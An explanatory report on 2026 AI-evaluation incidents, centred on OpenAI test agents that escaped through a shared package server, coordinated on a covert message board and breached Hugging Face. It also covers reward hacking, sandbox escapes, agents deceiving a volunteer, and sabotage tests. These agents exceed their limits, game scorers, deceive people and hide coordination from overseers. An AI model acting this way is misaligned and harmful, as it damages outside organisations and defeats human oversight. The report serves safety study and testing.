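# AI test failures of 2026: agents that acted outside their limits, and what this means for testing

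## How AI models are tested for dangerous abilities

Dangerous-capability testing measures whether an AI model has abilities that would cause serious harm if misused, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to make a biological weapon. Most of it happens before release. AI companies run many of the tests themselves and also give early access to outside testers, including the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular, a private firm that tests models for security risks. The results help a company decide what safeguards a model needs before the public gets it.

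In the summer of 2026, AI models attacked real targets during several tests of their hacking ability. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its models had bypassed the controls isolating them from the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported break-ins at three organisations in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). AISI disclosed in its *Incident Report* that an agent had tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. These events are easier to understand with some knowledge of how such tests normally work.

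### Agents, runs and transcripts

An agent is an AI model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a browser. A language model by itself only produces text, so testers connect it to a program that finds the commands in that text, carries them out on a computer and returns the results. The model then writes its next command. A run is one attempt by one agent at one test task. The transcript of a run records the model's written reasoning, which researchers call the chain of thought, along with its actions and their results. Anthropic describes reading the chain of thought as useful but imperfect, because models do not always write down everything that drives an action.

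According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, a typical round of pre-release testing involves at least thousands of simulations, covering the new model and a baseline model for comparison, with a turnaround of two to three days. A single simulation can run for hundreds of turns. Irregular still considers manual review necessary but acknowledges that people alone cannot review that much material.

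### One task from prompt to score

The basic exercise in hacking tests is the capture-the-flag task, a format taken from human hacking competitions. The agent must find a hidden piece of data, the flag, on a target machine.

In an invented example, a tester prompts an agent to act as a security expert examining a fictional freight company. The tester gives it the addresses of two machines, a public web server and an internal database, and says that the flag, a string of thirty-two letters and digits, is somewhere in the database. The tester adds that these two machines are the only permitted targets. That restriction sets the scope, meaning the systems and actions that a test permits. Testers sometimes have a scope in mind without writing it down.

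The agent starts by looking at what the web server offers. It finds a login page for staff, tries a known flaw that this version of the software turns out not to have, and wastes forty steps on it. Then it discovers that one account has a weak password. Behind the login is a carelessly stored backup file, and the file contains credentials for the database. The agent signs in, finds the string and submits it. A scoring program compares the string with the right answer, and since they match, the run counts as a success. Had the agent used up its budget first, the run would have counted as a failure, however close it was. (Testers usually set the budget in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.)

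A model may approach the same task differently each time, so testers repeat the task and report a success rate. If the agent finds the freight company's flag in six runs out of ten, it scores 60%. For the harder tasks in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI averaged five runs per model, with up to 50 million tokens each. On expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time in the spring of 2026.

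When a model solves a task, it shows that it has the ability being tested, which *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes as a lower bound. Failure is much weaker evidence that the ability is missing, since the same model might have succeeded with more tokens or better tools. For example, AISI allowed Mythos Preview 100 million tokens on its longer exercises and expected the results to keep improving beyond that limit.

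Those longer exercises take place in cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built for hacking exercises. A capture-the-flag task mostly tests one skill, while a real attack chains dozens of steps across several machines. One AISI range, called "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. Range results can therefore show partial progress that a plain capture-the-flag score would not. The two formats can also be combined by placing a flag at the end of a range.

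Ranges are easier than real networks partly because, as AISI notes, they have no active defenders and don't penalize an agent for setting off an alarm. The scoring also doesn't reward restraint.

### Why testers take safeguards off

Released models come with cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous hacking activity. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that Anthropic's classifiers check the model's inputs and outputs in real time and block activity such as malware development. Testers usually switch classifiers off when they measure a model's abilities.

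Suppose a filter halts the freight company test at the first password attempt. The model would score zero whether it was about to fail or about to get through the whole network, so the score would not show its ability. Testers want to measure the upper limit of that ability because the model's developer has to know how much its safeguards must hold back. Simon Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, quotes OpenAI's statement that it runs tests without production classifiers to "estimate maximal cyber capabilities". Filters would also cut short many valid runs because, according to Irregular, most classifiers flag the legitimate hacking in a test as a problem.

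Developers can switch off the filters around a model without changing the model itself. In the tests where Anthropic found its break-ins, the Claude models still had their safety training, though Anthropic sometimes tests "helpful-only" versions without it. OpenAI said in the statement Willison quotes that its models had "reduced cyber refusals", which suggests that the models themselves had been made less likely to refuse. "Safeguards off" can therefore mean different things at different companies, and a comparison of their incidents has to allow for that.

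Some testers also give agents internet access to make tests more realistic. Human attackers download tools and look things up, and Irregular argues that a scenario without controlled access is less realistic and therefore less useful as a warning. AISI gave the same reason for allowing access. Anthropic, however, says that most of its cyber tests have no internet connection and that it tells the model so in the prompt. ExploitGym, a set of 898 test tasks built from real software flaws, let agents reach a short list of sites for installing standard software and blocked everything else. This gives agents access to tools but doesn't let them use the whole web as an attacker would, and how much that extra realism is worth is a matter of judgment.

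Turning off the filters and opening the internet both make testing riskier. Without the filters, testers lose a barrier that would probably have mattered in 2026. Anthropic found that the classifiers of its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three break-ins it first reported, and OpenAI concluded in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that its production guardrails would have detected that attack as unsafe. Both companies made these findings after the event, about products they sell. Opening the internet removes a more basic protection, because an agent that attacks the wrong address may hit somebody's server, which it couldn't reach from a sealed network.

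### The layers of protection

Several things are supposed to keep an agent within its limits, and they work in quite different ways.

As a first safeguard, developers train models to refuse some requests and to avoid harm while carrying out others. This training is the only safeguard that goes wherever the model goes, but nobody can inspect it the way an engineer inspects a firewall.

Instructions tell the agent the limits of a particular task, but they can have gaps. In AISI's July test, according to OpenAI (2026), the prompt identified the networks that agents could attack and named several systems as out of bounds, but did not explain how agents could and could not use the open internet. AISI explained that it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training, meaning training to act as their developers intend, needed such instructions. In other words, testers had relied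 on this training to make up for gaps in the instructions. Telling an agent "you have no internet access" also does not set a limit, as "do not use the internet" does. It only describes the agent's surroundings, and it may be false.

Filters, when they are on, check what goes into and comes out of the model whatever its training or instructions.

A sandbox is an isolated computer environment meant to keep an agent away from other systems. In *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, AISI describes three types of isolation: limits on the tools an agent has, limits that stop it from taking over the computer that hosts the sandbox, and limits on which other systems it can reach over the network. The model itself usually runs outside the sandbox. In AISI's design, the testing software also runs outside and sends the model's commands in. When an agent "escapes", its commands take effect on machines outside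 the sandbox, but the model has not copied itself anywhere.

The last layer is monitoring, in which a person or a program watches what the agent does, either live, while the run can still be stopped, or by reviewing the record afterwards. Hacking tests are hard to monitor because the agent's task is to attack, so almost everything in the record looks like an attack. Irregular reports that incidents in its environments were also rare, appearing in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually late in the run.

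A test can fail at one of these layers while the others hold. In AISI's case, the sandbox worked as intended, and no agent tried to break out of it or attack AISI's own systems. But the sandbox did little to protect people outside AISI, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. The filters were also off. The remaining protections for those people were the models' training, a prompt that did not address the risk to them, and general security monitoring that AISI had not designed for watching evaluations. Anthropic acknowledged a simpler version of the same weakness, saying it had relied largely on one layer, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several.

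AISI wrote that good containment should not depend on the model choosing to stay within its boundaries, and Anthropic wrote that Claude should behave appropriately when other layers fail. These lessons are compatible and probably both right, since each layer has to be good enough to work when another fails.

### Four kinds of breach

An unsanctioned action is any action outside the scope of the test. Only some of these actions are escapes, and different kinds have different causes and fixes.

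An agent can escape its sandbox by exploiting a flaw in the software that confines it. OpenAI's models did this through a zero-day vulnerability, a flaw unknown to the software's makers, in the component that let them install packages. Exploiting such a flaw takes skill, so the escape is evidence of the models' ability as well as their conduct.

Misusing access takes no such skill, because the agent already has an outside connection. The testers may have provided it deliberately, as AISI did, or by mistake, as in Irregular's environments, where a misconfiguration gave models internet access despite a prompt stating that they had none. There is no flaw in the sandbox to patch in these cases, so someone has to check the settings or reconsider whether the agent needs the connection.

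An agent cheats the scorer when it gets the flag by a route that the task was not supposed to allow. In the freight company example, the agent might find a published solution online or probe the testing software until it finds the answer. The scoring program accepts the correct string either way. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal that is out of scope or against the rules, whether or not the model meant to deceive. Reward hacking is a related term, used especially about training, for getting a high score in any way the task's designers did not intend. Even if cheating harms nobody outside the test, it makes the score unreliable, because a model can appear to have an ability that it never used. AISI therefore reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes scores.

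The remaining kind is deceiving or attacking people outside the test. In AISI's most serious case, an agent invented identities and used them to pressure a real volunteer to accept its code. An agent that is allowed to go online may not have to get past any technical barrier if it is exploiting someone's trust.

One run can combine several of these. OpenAI's agents left their sandbox and attacked an outside company to steal the answers to the test.

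### What a model can do and what it tends to do

The tests described so far measure ability, while propensity tests measure what a model tends to do when it has a choice. The freight task measures whether the agent can reach the database. To test propensity, testers might place a third machine on the same network, declare it off limits, make it the easiest way in, and count how often the agent accesses it. AISI ran a test of this general type in September 2026, using simulations to measure how often OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks that plant malicious code in software other people install).

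Propensity is harder to measure, and the field has spent far less effort on it. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues that one thing missing was a proper mathematical model. For abilities there is a standard one. Write θ for the system's ability and b for the difficulty of a task, and the chance of success is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)),

which is one half when the two are equal and climbs towards certainty as ability pulls ahead. More is always better. With a tendency it often isn't. An agent that is too cautious never tries the weak password, and one that is too bold attacks machines it should leave alone. The paper therefore uses a "bilogistic" model, with one curve that rises and another that falls, so that success is likeliest when the tendency lies inside a band. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) builds on this with tasks that carry a lower and an upper bound,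 and notes that the European Union's code of practice for AI suggests taking propensities into account.

This work is at an early stage. The first paper's four test dimensions were risk aversion, introversion, a preference for red or blue, and the habit of offering opinions beyond one's knowledge. None of them measured whether a model stays within scope. Developers' own reports can be just as limited. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a model for programming, warns that unsafe propensities tend to emerge unpredictably as models grow, but it gives results for only one propensity assessment, on honesty.

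A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test, though this is mostly not a problem for tests of ability. In *Investigating models for misalignment*, AISI built a more realistic simulation of coding work inside an AI company and found that none of the three Claude models it tested sabotaged safety research. But the models could still reliably tell such tests from ordinary work when researchers asked them to. A clean result may therefore be partly due to the model recognising the test.

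The tests that led to the 2026 incidents were designed to measure ability, but the incidents gave unplanned evidence about propensity. To measure ability, the testers had instructed the agents to attack something and turned the filters off. AISI cautioned that it had seen a small number of events under very specific conditions, and could not yet say how likely the same behaviour would be elsewhere.

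## Signs before July 2026 that agents would step outside their tests

Tests of ability had already produced unplanned evidence of this kind. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* of September 2024, a developer's report on a new model's abilities and risks, describes an early case. A version of the o1-preview model without its final safety training was attempting a capture-the-flag task, but a bug had kept the target machine from starting. The model searched the network for the target and found a management interface that a configuration mistake had left open. It used the interface to investigate the fault, failed to fix it, and then launched a new copy of the target that revealed the flag.

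OpenAI called this benign, the sort of troubleshooting it expects a model to do, but also said it showed "key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking". Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with different goals will tend to want the same means, such as money or access. Both descriptions fit. The model damaged nothing, and the barrier it crossed was not one OpenAI relied on for security, but it met an otherwise impossible goal by acquiring access that nobody meant it to have.

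Three months later, OpenAI reported in the system card for the finished o1 that it had not seen such reward hacking again on its hacking tasks. At that point, the episode could have looked like a quirk of an early model.

### Cheating on programming tasks in 2025

METR, a nonprofit that assesses whether advanced AI could cause catastrophes, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that models from several developers had cheated, OpenAI's o3 most of all. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program. Its program looked up the answer that the scoring software had already worked out and interfered with the timing, so that it seemed to finish almost instantly.

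How often o3 cheated depended on the task. METR caught it cheating in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, the rate was roughly 30%, more than 43 times higher, and on one of those problems o3 eventually cheated in every run. One explanation METR suggested is that o3 could read the whole scoring program on RE-Bench.

Misunderstanding explains little of this cheating. After o3 produced a cheating plan, the researchers asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. They also tested different added instructions on one task, running each version 20 times. Telling the model not to cheat made almost no difference. When they presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of the 20 runs, though they suspected the model could tell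 that the story was contrived. This was a single task and a single model, but it suggested that a sentence in the prompt might not be enough to set an agent's limits.

METR nevertheless judged o3's cheating "relatively benign (if annoying)", because the model cheated in obvious ways and openly described what it was doing. METR worried more that developers would punish the cheating they could see and so teach models to hide it. NIST, the US standards agency, also discussed how loopholes in test tasks could prevent an evaluation from measuring what it should.

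### Sandboxes and broken tasks in early 2026

By the spring of 2026, UK AISI had found that leading models could reliably break out of sandboxes that had common configuration mistakes. It also studied a subtler weakness, the information that a sandbox reveals to the agent inside it. For its *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, published in April, researchers put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on their research platform, blocked all its outside connections except the one to its language model, and prompted it to learn all it could about how and why they had deployed it.

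The agent identified AISI by name from traces in the network settings and learned an employee's full name from a username. With a single request, it obtained the names of more than a thousand customised models, which it used to build an accurate timeline of AISI's research. The researchers tightened the sandbox after each round, but the agent repeatedly found the same information in other ways.

OpenClaw was following instructions, so the experiment measured what an agent can discover, not whether it would look without being asked. AISI worried that an agent with internet access might pass such details to outside services, or that it might behave differently once it realized it was in a test. Emptying the sandbox may not help with the second problem, since an empty environment also suggests a test.

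In a better-known case from the same month, Anthropic instructed an earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview to try to escape a sandbox, and it succeeded. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) recounted that the model emailed the researcher and then, without being asked, posted online about what it had done. The footnotes to the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* add that the model showed no ability to reach its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) or Anthropic's internal systems. The escape was evidence of the model's ability, while the posts were a small piece of evidence about its propensity to go beyond its instructions.

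Meanwhile, AISI was counting how often models broke the rules of its hacking tests unprompted. It used an automated monitor to read the transcripts, and checked the monitor against examples of cheating that people had found by hand. All five models in the analysis tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and its rate of cheating, and took this to mean that the details of training matter a good deal.

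One run resembled what happened later in the summer. AISI had accidentally made a task impossible to solve by misconfiguring it, much as a bug had done to o1-preview's task in 2024. The agent kept looking for a way to cheat, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. This set off a security alert. AISI reported no damage or leak, but said the attempt could have worked against less carefully built infrastructure. It published the account on 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI disclosed its own incident, so other testers could not have learned from it beforehand.

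### METR's catalogue of incidents

METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026 and published the results in May as its Frontier Risk Report. According to the summary in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents facing hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to complete them or to appear to have done so. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

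In the study, METR also assessed whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal one, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

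The report drew on a collection of incidents that became widely known after July. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* put the number at 44 and attributed it to the May report. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* confirms the figure, but as a running total that METR updates as it finds new cases. METR took 18 of the incidents from its own ability tests and 24 from public documents, and companies shared the other two anonymously. Most of the public cases probably happened in real use, so the collection is not a list of 44 test failures or 44 escapes.

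METR picked the most interesting cases of cheating from its own tests, and 21 of the public incidents come from Anthropic's system cards, which may reflect how much Anthropic publishes as well as how its models behave. The collection therefore can't show how often such incidents happen. METR scored each incident for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its scope) and for deception. In 25 cases the agent did some of both, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident, "if applied". METR added that it could not rule out much worse incidents that companies had missed or kept to themselves.

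### Tests for sabotage

AISI also tested propensity directly, by checking whether models would sabotage AI safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes the first round in detail. The model under test acts as a research assistant inside an AI company, while a second model simulates the user and the results of commands. The researchers vary the goal of the research, the work involved, whether a person is present, and whether the research would change the model doing it. In one combination, the model might have to write training data that makes its own successor less inclined to preserve itself. It could do the job properly, refuse, or quietly do it badly.

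None of the four models in UK AISI's earlier round of tests sabotaged anything, though two often refused. The institute's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* expanded the suite to 297 scenarios, tested Mythos Preview and three other Claude models, and again found no spontaneous sabotage. The two newest models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, also almost never refused.

A second test measured whether models would continue sabotage already under way. The researchers had another model produce realistic records of an assistant undermining its task, cut each record short, and gave it to the tested model as its own history. The model could then correct the damage or carry on. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. An earlier version of Mythos Preview had done so in 12%, according to *Excerpts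 and Notes on Mythos Model Card*. When Mythos Preview carried on from a history that included reasoning about sabotage, its private reasoning did not match what it told the user 65% of the time, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. AISI could not explain the difference. It considers this test less direct evidence because a model may never inherit such a history in real work.

AISI's main caveat about the clean result was that the models could tell, when asked, that these were tests, and might have behaved well for that reason. Souly and colleagues had already noted that a model might sabotage research only when it was highly confident it wouldn't be caught.

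Also, 297 runs are too few to reliably detect rare misbehavior. If a model misbehaves with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing no misbehavior in 297 independent runs is (1 − p)^297. This falls below 5% only when p exceeds about 1%. At one in 10,000, the upper limit Irregular gave for the rate of incidents in its environments, 297 runs would show no misbehavior 97% of the time. AISI may have run each scenario more than once, but it would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing misbehavior at that rate.

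Sabotage, in which an agent works against its task, is also a different fault from the one that caused trouble in the summer, when agents pursued their tasks too hard, for example by breaking into a stranger's server to find a flag. Opus 4.7 never continued sabotage, but it tried to cheat in 9.1% of AISI's hacking runs, more often than Mythos Preview did, and it was one of the models involved in the break-ins that Anthropic later found.

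### What the pre-release audits covered

Anthropic found part of the problem in its own audits. For example, it had recorded Mythos Preview using low-level access to a computer's running processes to search for users' credentials. When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5 before its release in June 2026, it again noted that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions. But it rated the model's overall conduct as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's, slightly worse than Mythos Preview's and better than that of all earlier Claude models.

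The audits left out a situation that turned out to matter. In its later assessment of the break-ins, Anthropic acknowledged that it had never tested a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and could not be solved within its scope. It has since also been adding runs of thousands of turns and settings with several agents.

The audits also failed to settle whether to include one kind of training exercise. Anthropic had built some early exercises with impossible tasks, which rewarded the model only for accepting failure without trying to get round the obstacle. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these exercises and another without them. The version without them scored slightly worse on the alignment tests, but the gap was within the usual variation between Anthropic's training runs. Staff found that version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company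 now thinks leaving the exercises out was a mistake.

### Why containment stayed as it was

Testers acted on some of these findings, mostly to protect their own systems. AISI hardened the OpenClaw sandbox and secured its systems further after the broken task. OpenAI's setup in 2024 had held because its security did not depend on the part that failed. In each case the systems at risk belonged to the tester, and a tester cannot put a second barrier around someone else's server.

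Treating the problem as cheating probably also made it seem less serious. An evaluator who finds a cheating run can discard the score, which is enough as long as a false score is the worst outcome. OpenAI and METR reasonably called what they saw benign, but METR's judgement depended partly on how clumsy the cheating was, and a more capable model might cheat more skilfully.

Testers also trusted the models' training. AISI tested agents under "deliberately permissive conditions" and saw no clear need to tell trained models how they could use the internet. None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents said which systems were in scope, either. The prompt writers may have made the same assumption, or they may simply have thought a rule about outsiders was pointless because the prompts said there was no internet connection.

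The assumption had some basis. Many people who would exploit a loophole in a game would never burgle a house to win it, and METR had suggested that models might treat hacking tasks as a game in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge. But o3 had recognised that its plan went against the user's wishes and cheated anyway, so a tester who left the limits unstated was relying on newer models to behave differently.

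In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's systems during a hacking test. The public first heard about any of these break-ins six months later, and Anthropic did not find the transcript of this one until August.

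## How OpenAI's test agents came to break into Hugging Face

The first break-in the public heard about grew out of tests on ExploitGym, the set of tasks built from real software flaws. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) takes 520 of its 898 tasks from ordinary programs, 193 from the Linux kernel (the core of an operating system that many servers use) and 185 from the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The agent gets the program's source code, a description of the flaw and an input that sets it off. Setting off the flaw often only crashes the program, and the agent has to develop it into an attack that runs code with privileges it should not have. To prove it has done so, the agent fetches a flag that only such code can reach. A second AI agent then reads the transcript and rejects the attempt if the first agent got in by an easier route.

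These tasks are hard. In May 2026 the best model, Claude Mythos Preview, solved 157 of them within a two-hour limit, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120. Some may have no solution, because an attacker can't always exploit a flaw that crashes a program. OpenAI found 198 tasks, out of 898, that none of its models had solved before the incident. OpenAI ran ExploitGym on its own computers without involving the benchmark's maintainers, and OpenAI's version left out the second check.

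### One server that every agent could reach

For each run, OpenAI's research platform set up a sandbox with a command line and other tools. Agents often need extra software packages to do their work. OpenAI did not want them to fetch packages straight from the internet, so it ran its own package server, using a product called Artifactory from the company JFrog. An agent asked this server for a package, and the server either downloaded it from a public source or handed over a stored copy. ExploitGym agents had no other permitted way out. (Some training tasks also allowed browsing through a separate, filtered service.)

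In hindsight, the arrangement had two weaknesses. The package server could reach the internet, so an agent that gained control of it could too. Many agents also used the same server with the same login, so agents that were supposed to work alone could leave things there for each other.

### Notes in May

Agents began misusing the server during training, weeks before the tests that led to the break-in. On 8 May, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, an agent got a spreadsheet task that depended on Google Drive files it couldn't open. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried and failed to make the package server fetch the files, but in doing so it wrote a file to the server. (The report's table of events dates the first such file to 20 April.) On 12 May another agent, which was missing a protein database, left a note on the server that read "Agent seeks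 [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found the notes and added their own, using the server as a message board. They did all this through the shared login, without hacking anything.

By 26 May agents had used a flaw in the server to make it send internet requests for them, as the first agent had tried to do. They did this partly by using information from the message board. On the same day, agents using the browsing service found six exposed Hugging Face access tokens, which work much like passwords, and used them to create a repository and set up a small relay program on Hugging Face's platform. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack. Still, an agent had first used a stranger's Hugging Face token on 13 May, almost two months before the intrusion.

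OpenAI could first have stepped in around 26 May, when an internal team saw an agent using the message board and other agents on the internet when they should not have been. But by OpenAI's account, the people who led the response in July did not know the message board existed.

Executives may also have had a more general warning. The New York Times reported in September that two employees had emailed them months before the attack, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to the Times passage quoted in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026), executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to keep releases on time. The reporters had seen messages about the concern, but the claim that no new precautions followed comes from the employees. If the employees' account is right, they had identified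 one of the protections that turned out to be missing.

### The alert of 27 June

On 11 June OpenAI started training another experimental model, which it described as "highly persistent". The date comes from a talk OpenAI gave in August at Black Hat, a security conference, as reported in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). The new model could use the package server and read what earlier agents had left there. It appears to be the model that later did most of the damage.

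On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym used a previously unknown flaw to gain administrator rights on the package server. They created administrator accounts for themselves, and within three days they were running their own code on the server.

On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert because something in the research network was scanning for open connections. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package server to exchange messages and reach other machines. Responders had now found much of what was happening, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

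This was probably OpenAI's best chance. The team in May had seen odd behaviour during training, but the responders in June were looking at a hacking test in progress whose agents had moved beyond their targets. OpenAI's report gives no reason for the advice. The reason may have been that scanning a network is normal for an agent whose job is to attack something. But an ExploitGym task involves one vulnerable program on one target machine, and does not require scanning OpenAI's own network.

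The agents continued for another week, until they overloaded the package server and it went down late on 4 July. This time the responders found the extra administrator account and the added code, and realised that someone or something had taken over the server. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. On 6 July they brought up a rebuilt version without the shared login and with the vulnerable functions blocked. They also reported the flaw to JFrog. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

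The response repaired one hacked server quickly and fairly thoroughly, and wiped the message board as a side effect. But its leaders did not grasp that agents had been communicating, although the responders of 27 June had already identified a message board. So the decision to restart put persistent agents with very hard tasks back behind the same kind of server, which still had its internet connection.

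In *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, Sabin (2026) concluded from OpenAI's technical report that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI largely agrees. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the summary it published the same day, it changed "could have" to "should have".

### Back on the internet by 8 July

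The rebuilt server kept the agents off the internet for less than two days. Three attempts to reach the internet through it failed on 6 July, but just after midnight on 8 July (all times are UTC) an agent reached the public bug tracker of an open-source project. That afternoon, another agent started a new message board using a method that the repair had not blocked. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board by 13 July and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

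On 9 July two agents independently gained full control of the machine that hosted their sandbox. OpenAI's network controls blocked the second agent when it tried to connect to the internet, but it got around them by exploiting the package server again. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) notes that JFrog's release notes listed eight flaws in the server with credit to OpenAI.

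The blocked connection could have been another warning, but OpenAI's chronology lists no alert between 5 July and 19 July. OpenAI had monitors that read models' chains of thought but was not running them on these tests. It says the system it uses now would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be true, though by August OpenAI had been improving its monitors with the incident in mind.

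Once online, the agents looked for anything that would help them with ExploitGym. One of them found an application on Modal, a cloud computing service, where somebody was running what looked like CyberGym. *CyberGym* (2025) is an older set of tasks in which agents reproduce known software flaws, and many of ExploitGym's tasks come from it. The application required no login. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, an unknown third party had put it online with an access point that the original CyberGym doesn't have. The agent took control of the application and found no useful answers, but the agents now had a machine outside OpenAI to work from.

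They had also inferred that Hugging Face might host the test's solutions. On 10 July, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face tokens in a public dataset and posted them on the message board for the others.

### The intrusion of 11 to 13 July

Hugging Face automatically processes the datasets that people upload, using servers it calls workers. Early on Saturday 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset that exploited an unknown flaw in this processing, and a worker returned secret keys from Hugging Face's production systems. At 16:07 that day, an agent used a second flaw to run a command on a worker. Less than 13 hours later, the agents had administrator-level access across several clusters, groups of machines run as a single system.

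The 13 hours don't include a good deal of preparation. By the first command, the agents had held working user tokens for more than a day and production keys for about eleven hours. The pace is still striking, and the agents got in without access to the source code of the systems they were attacking. They also worked in parallel. Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of their actions, and according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 7,677 of these, more than 40%, fell on that Saturday.

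By 13 July, agents had run code on 41 production workers, taken full control of at least one production machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They had collected credentials for Hugging Face's databases, cloud accounts and internal messaging, and had used other credentials to join its private network. They also changed code in a private repository, but the change never reached a release.

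Customers lost much less. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a timeline in which Hugging Face reports that the agents accessed the content of five customer datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or CyberGym, and some operational records about search queries. The agents took files including a 731 MB private CyberGym file and a smaller private archive. They copied some private data into public datasets on Hugging Face, but encrypted the archive first.

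The loss was probably this small because the agents were only seeking help with a test. Their keys would have let an attacker with other aims do far more harm, and Hugging Face had to replace credentials and rebuild machines regardless of the motive.

### Which models did it

Two OpenAI models took part in the intrusion. The more active one was an internal research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. Agents running on it found the ways onto the internet, did much of the work on the message board and carried out the main chain of break-ins at Hugging Face. OpenAI's first statement called it a "pre-release model", which made it sound like a coming product. A week later, the company clarified that it had never planned to release the model.

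GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that customers could already use, played a smaller part. One Sol agent reproduced an attack that another agent had worked out and ran code on a different worker, where Hugging Face's permissions stopped it from getting much further. Other Sol agents read ten protected rows of an evaluation dataset and copied a few private rows into a public dataset. OpenAI ran these agents without the filters that customers get, but their involvement still makes it harder to attribute the whole episode to one strange experimental model.

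### Other organisations

The agents broke into no other company's platform as deeply as Hugging Face's, but they also used other people's accounts along the way. OpenAI (2026) counted four such accounts, on four outside services, in a 28 July update to its first statement. The agents used one as a relay, stored data in another and only read from the remaining two. Agents had also accessed a few accounts in other evaluations.

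The technical report gives more detail on two of the cases. One was the application on Modal, where the agents gained full control of a customer's sandbox. Modal confirmed that the agents had not compromised its platform. The other was a user's account at a service that the report calls only "Organization 1". Agents found the account's password in an archive of leaked text and used the account to store stolen credentials and attack files from 9 to 13 July. OpenAI found no sign that they had affected the service beyond that account.

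The agents also passed data through free web tools, such as text-sharing and webpage-screenshot sites, without breaking into them. An outside company cannot easily tell such traffic from ordinary use.

### How Hugging Face responded

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself. It uses a language model to sort through security signals, and several signals together revealed the agents. It closed the flaws, removed the agents from its clusters, rebuilt the affected machines, began replacing credentials and informed law enforcement. It also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response.

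The investigators first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. The models refused because the work involved submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' filters could not distinguish investigators from attackers. OpenAI had turned off filters of the same general kind to test the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model with public weights that it could run on its own machines, and completed in hours a reconstruction that would normally have taken days. It said it was not arguing against safeguards on commercial models, but advised other companies to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack.

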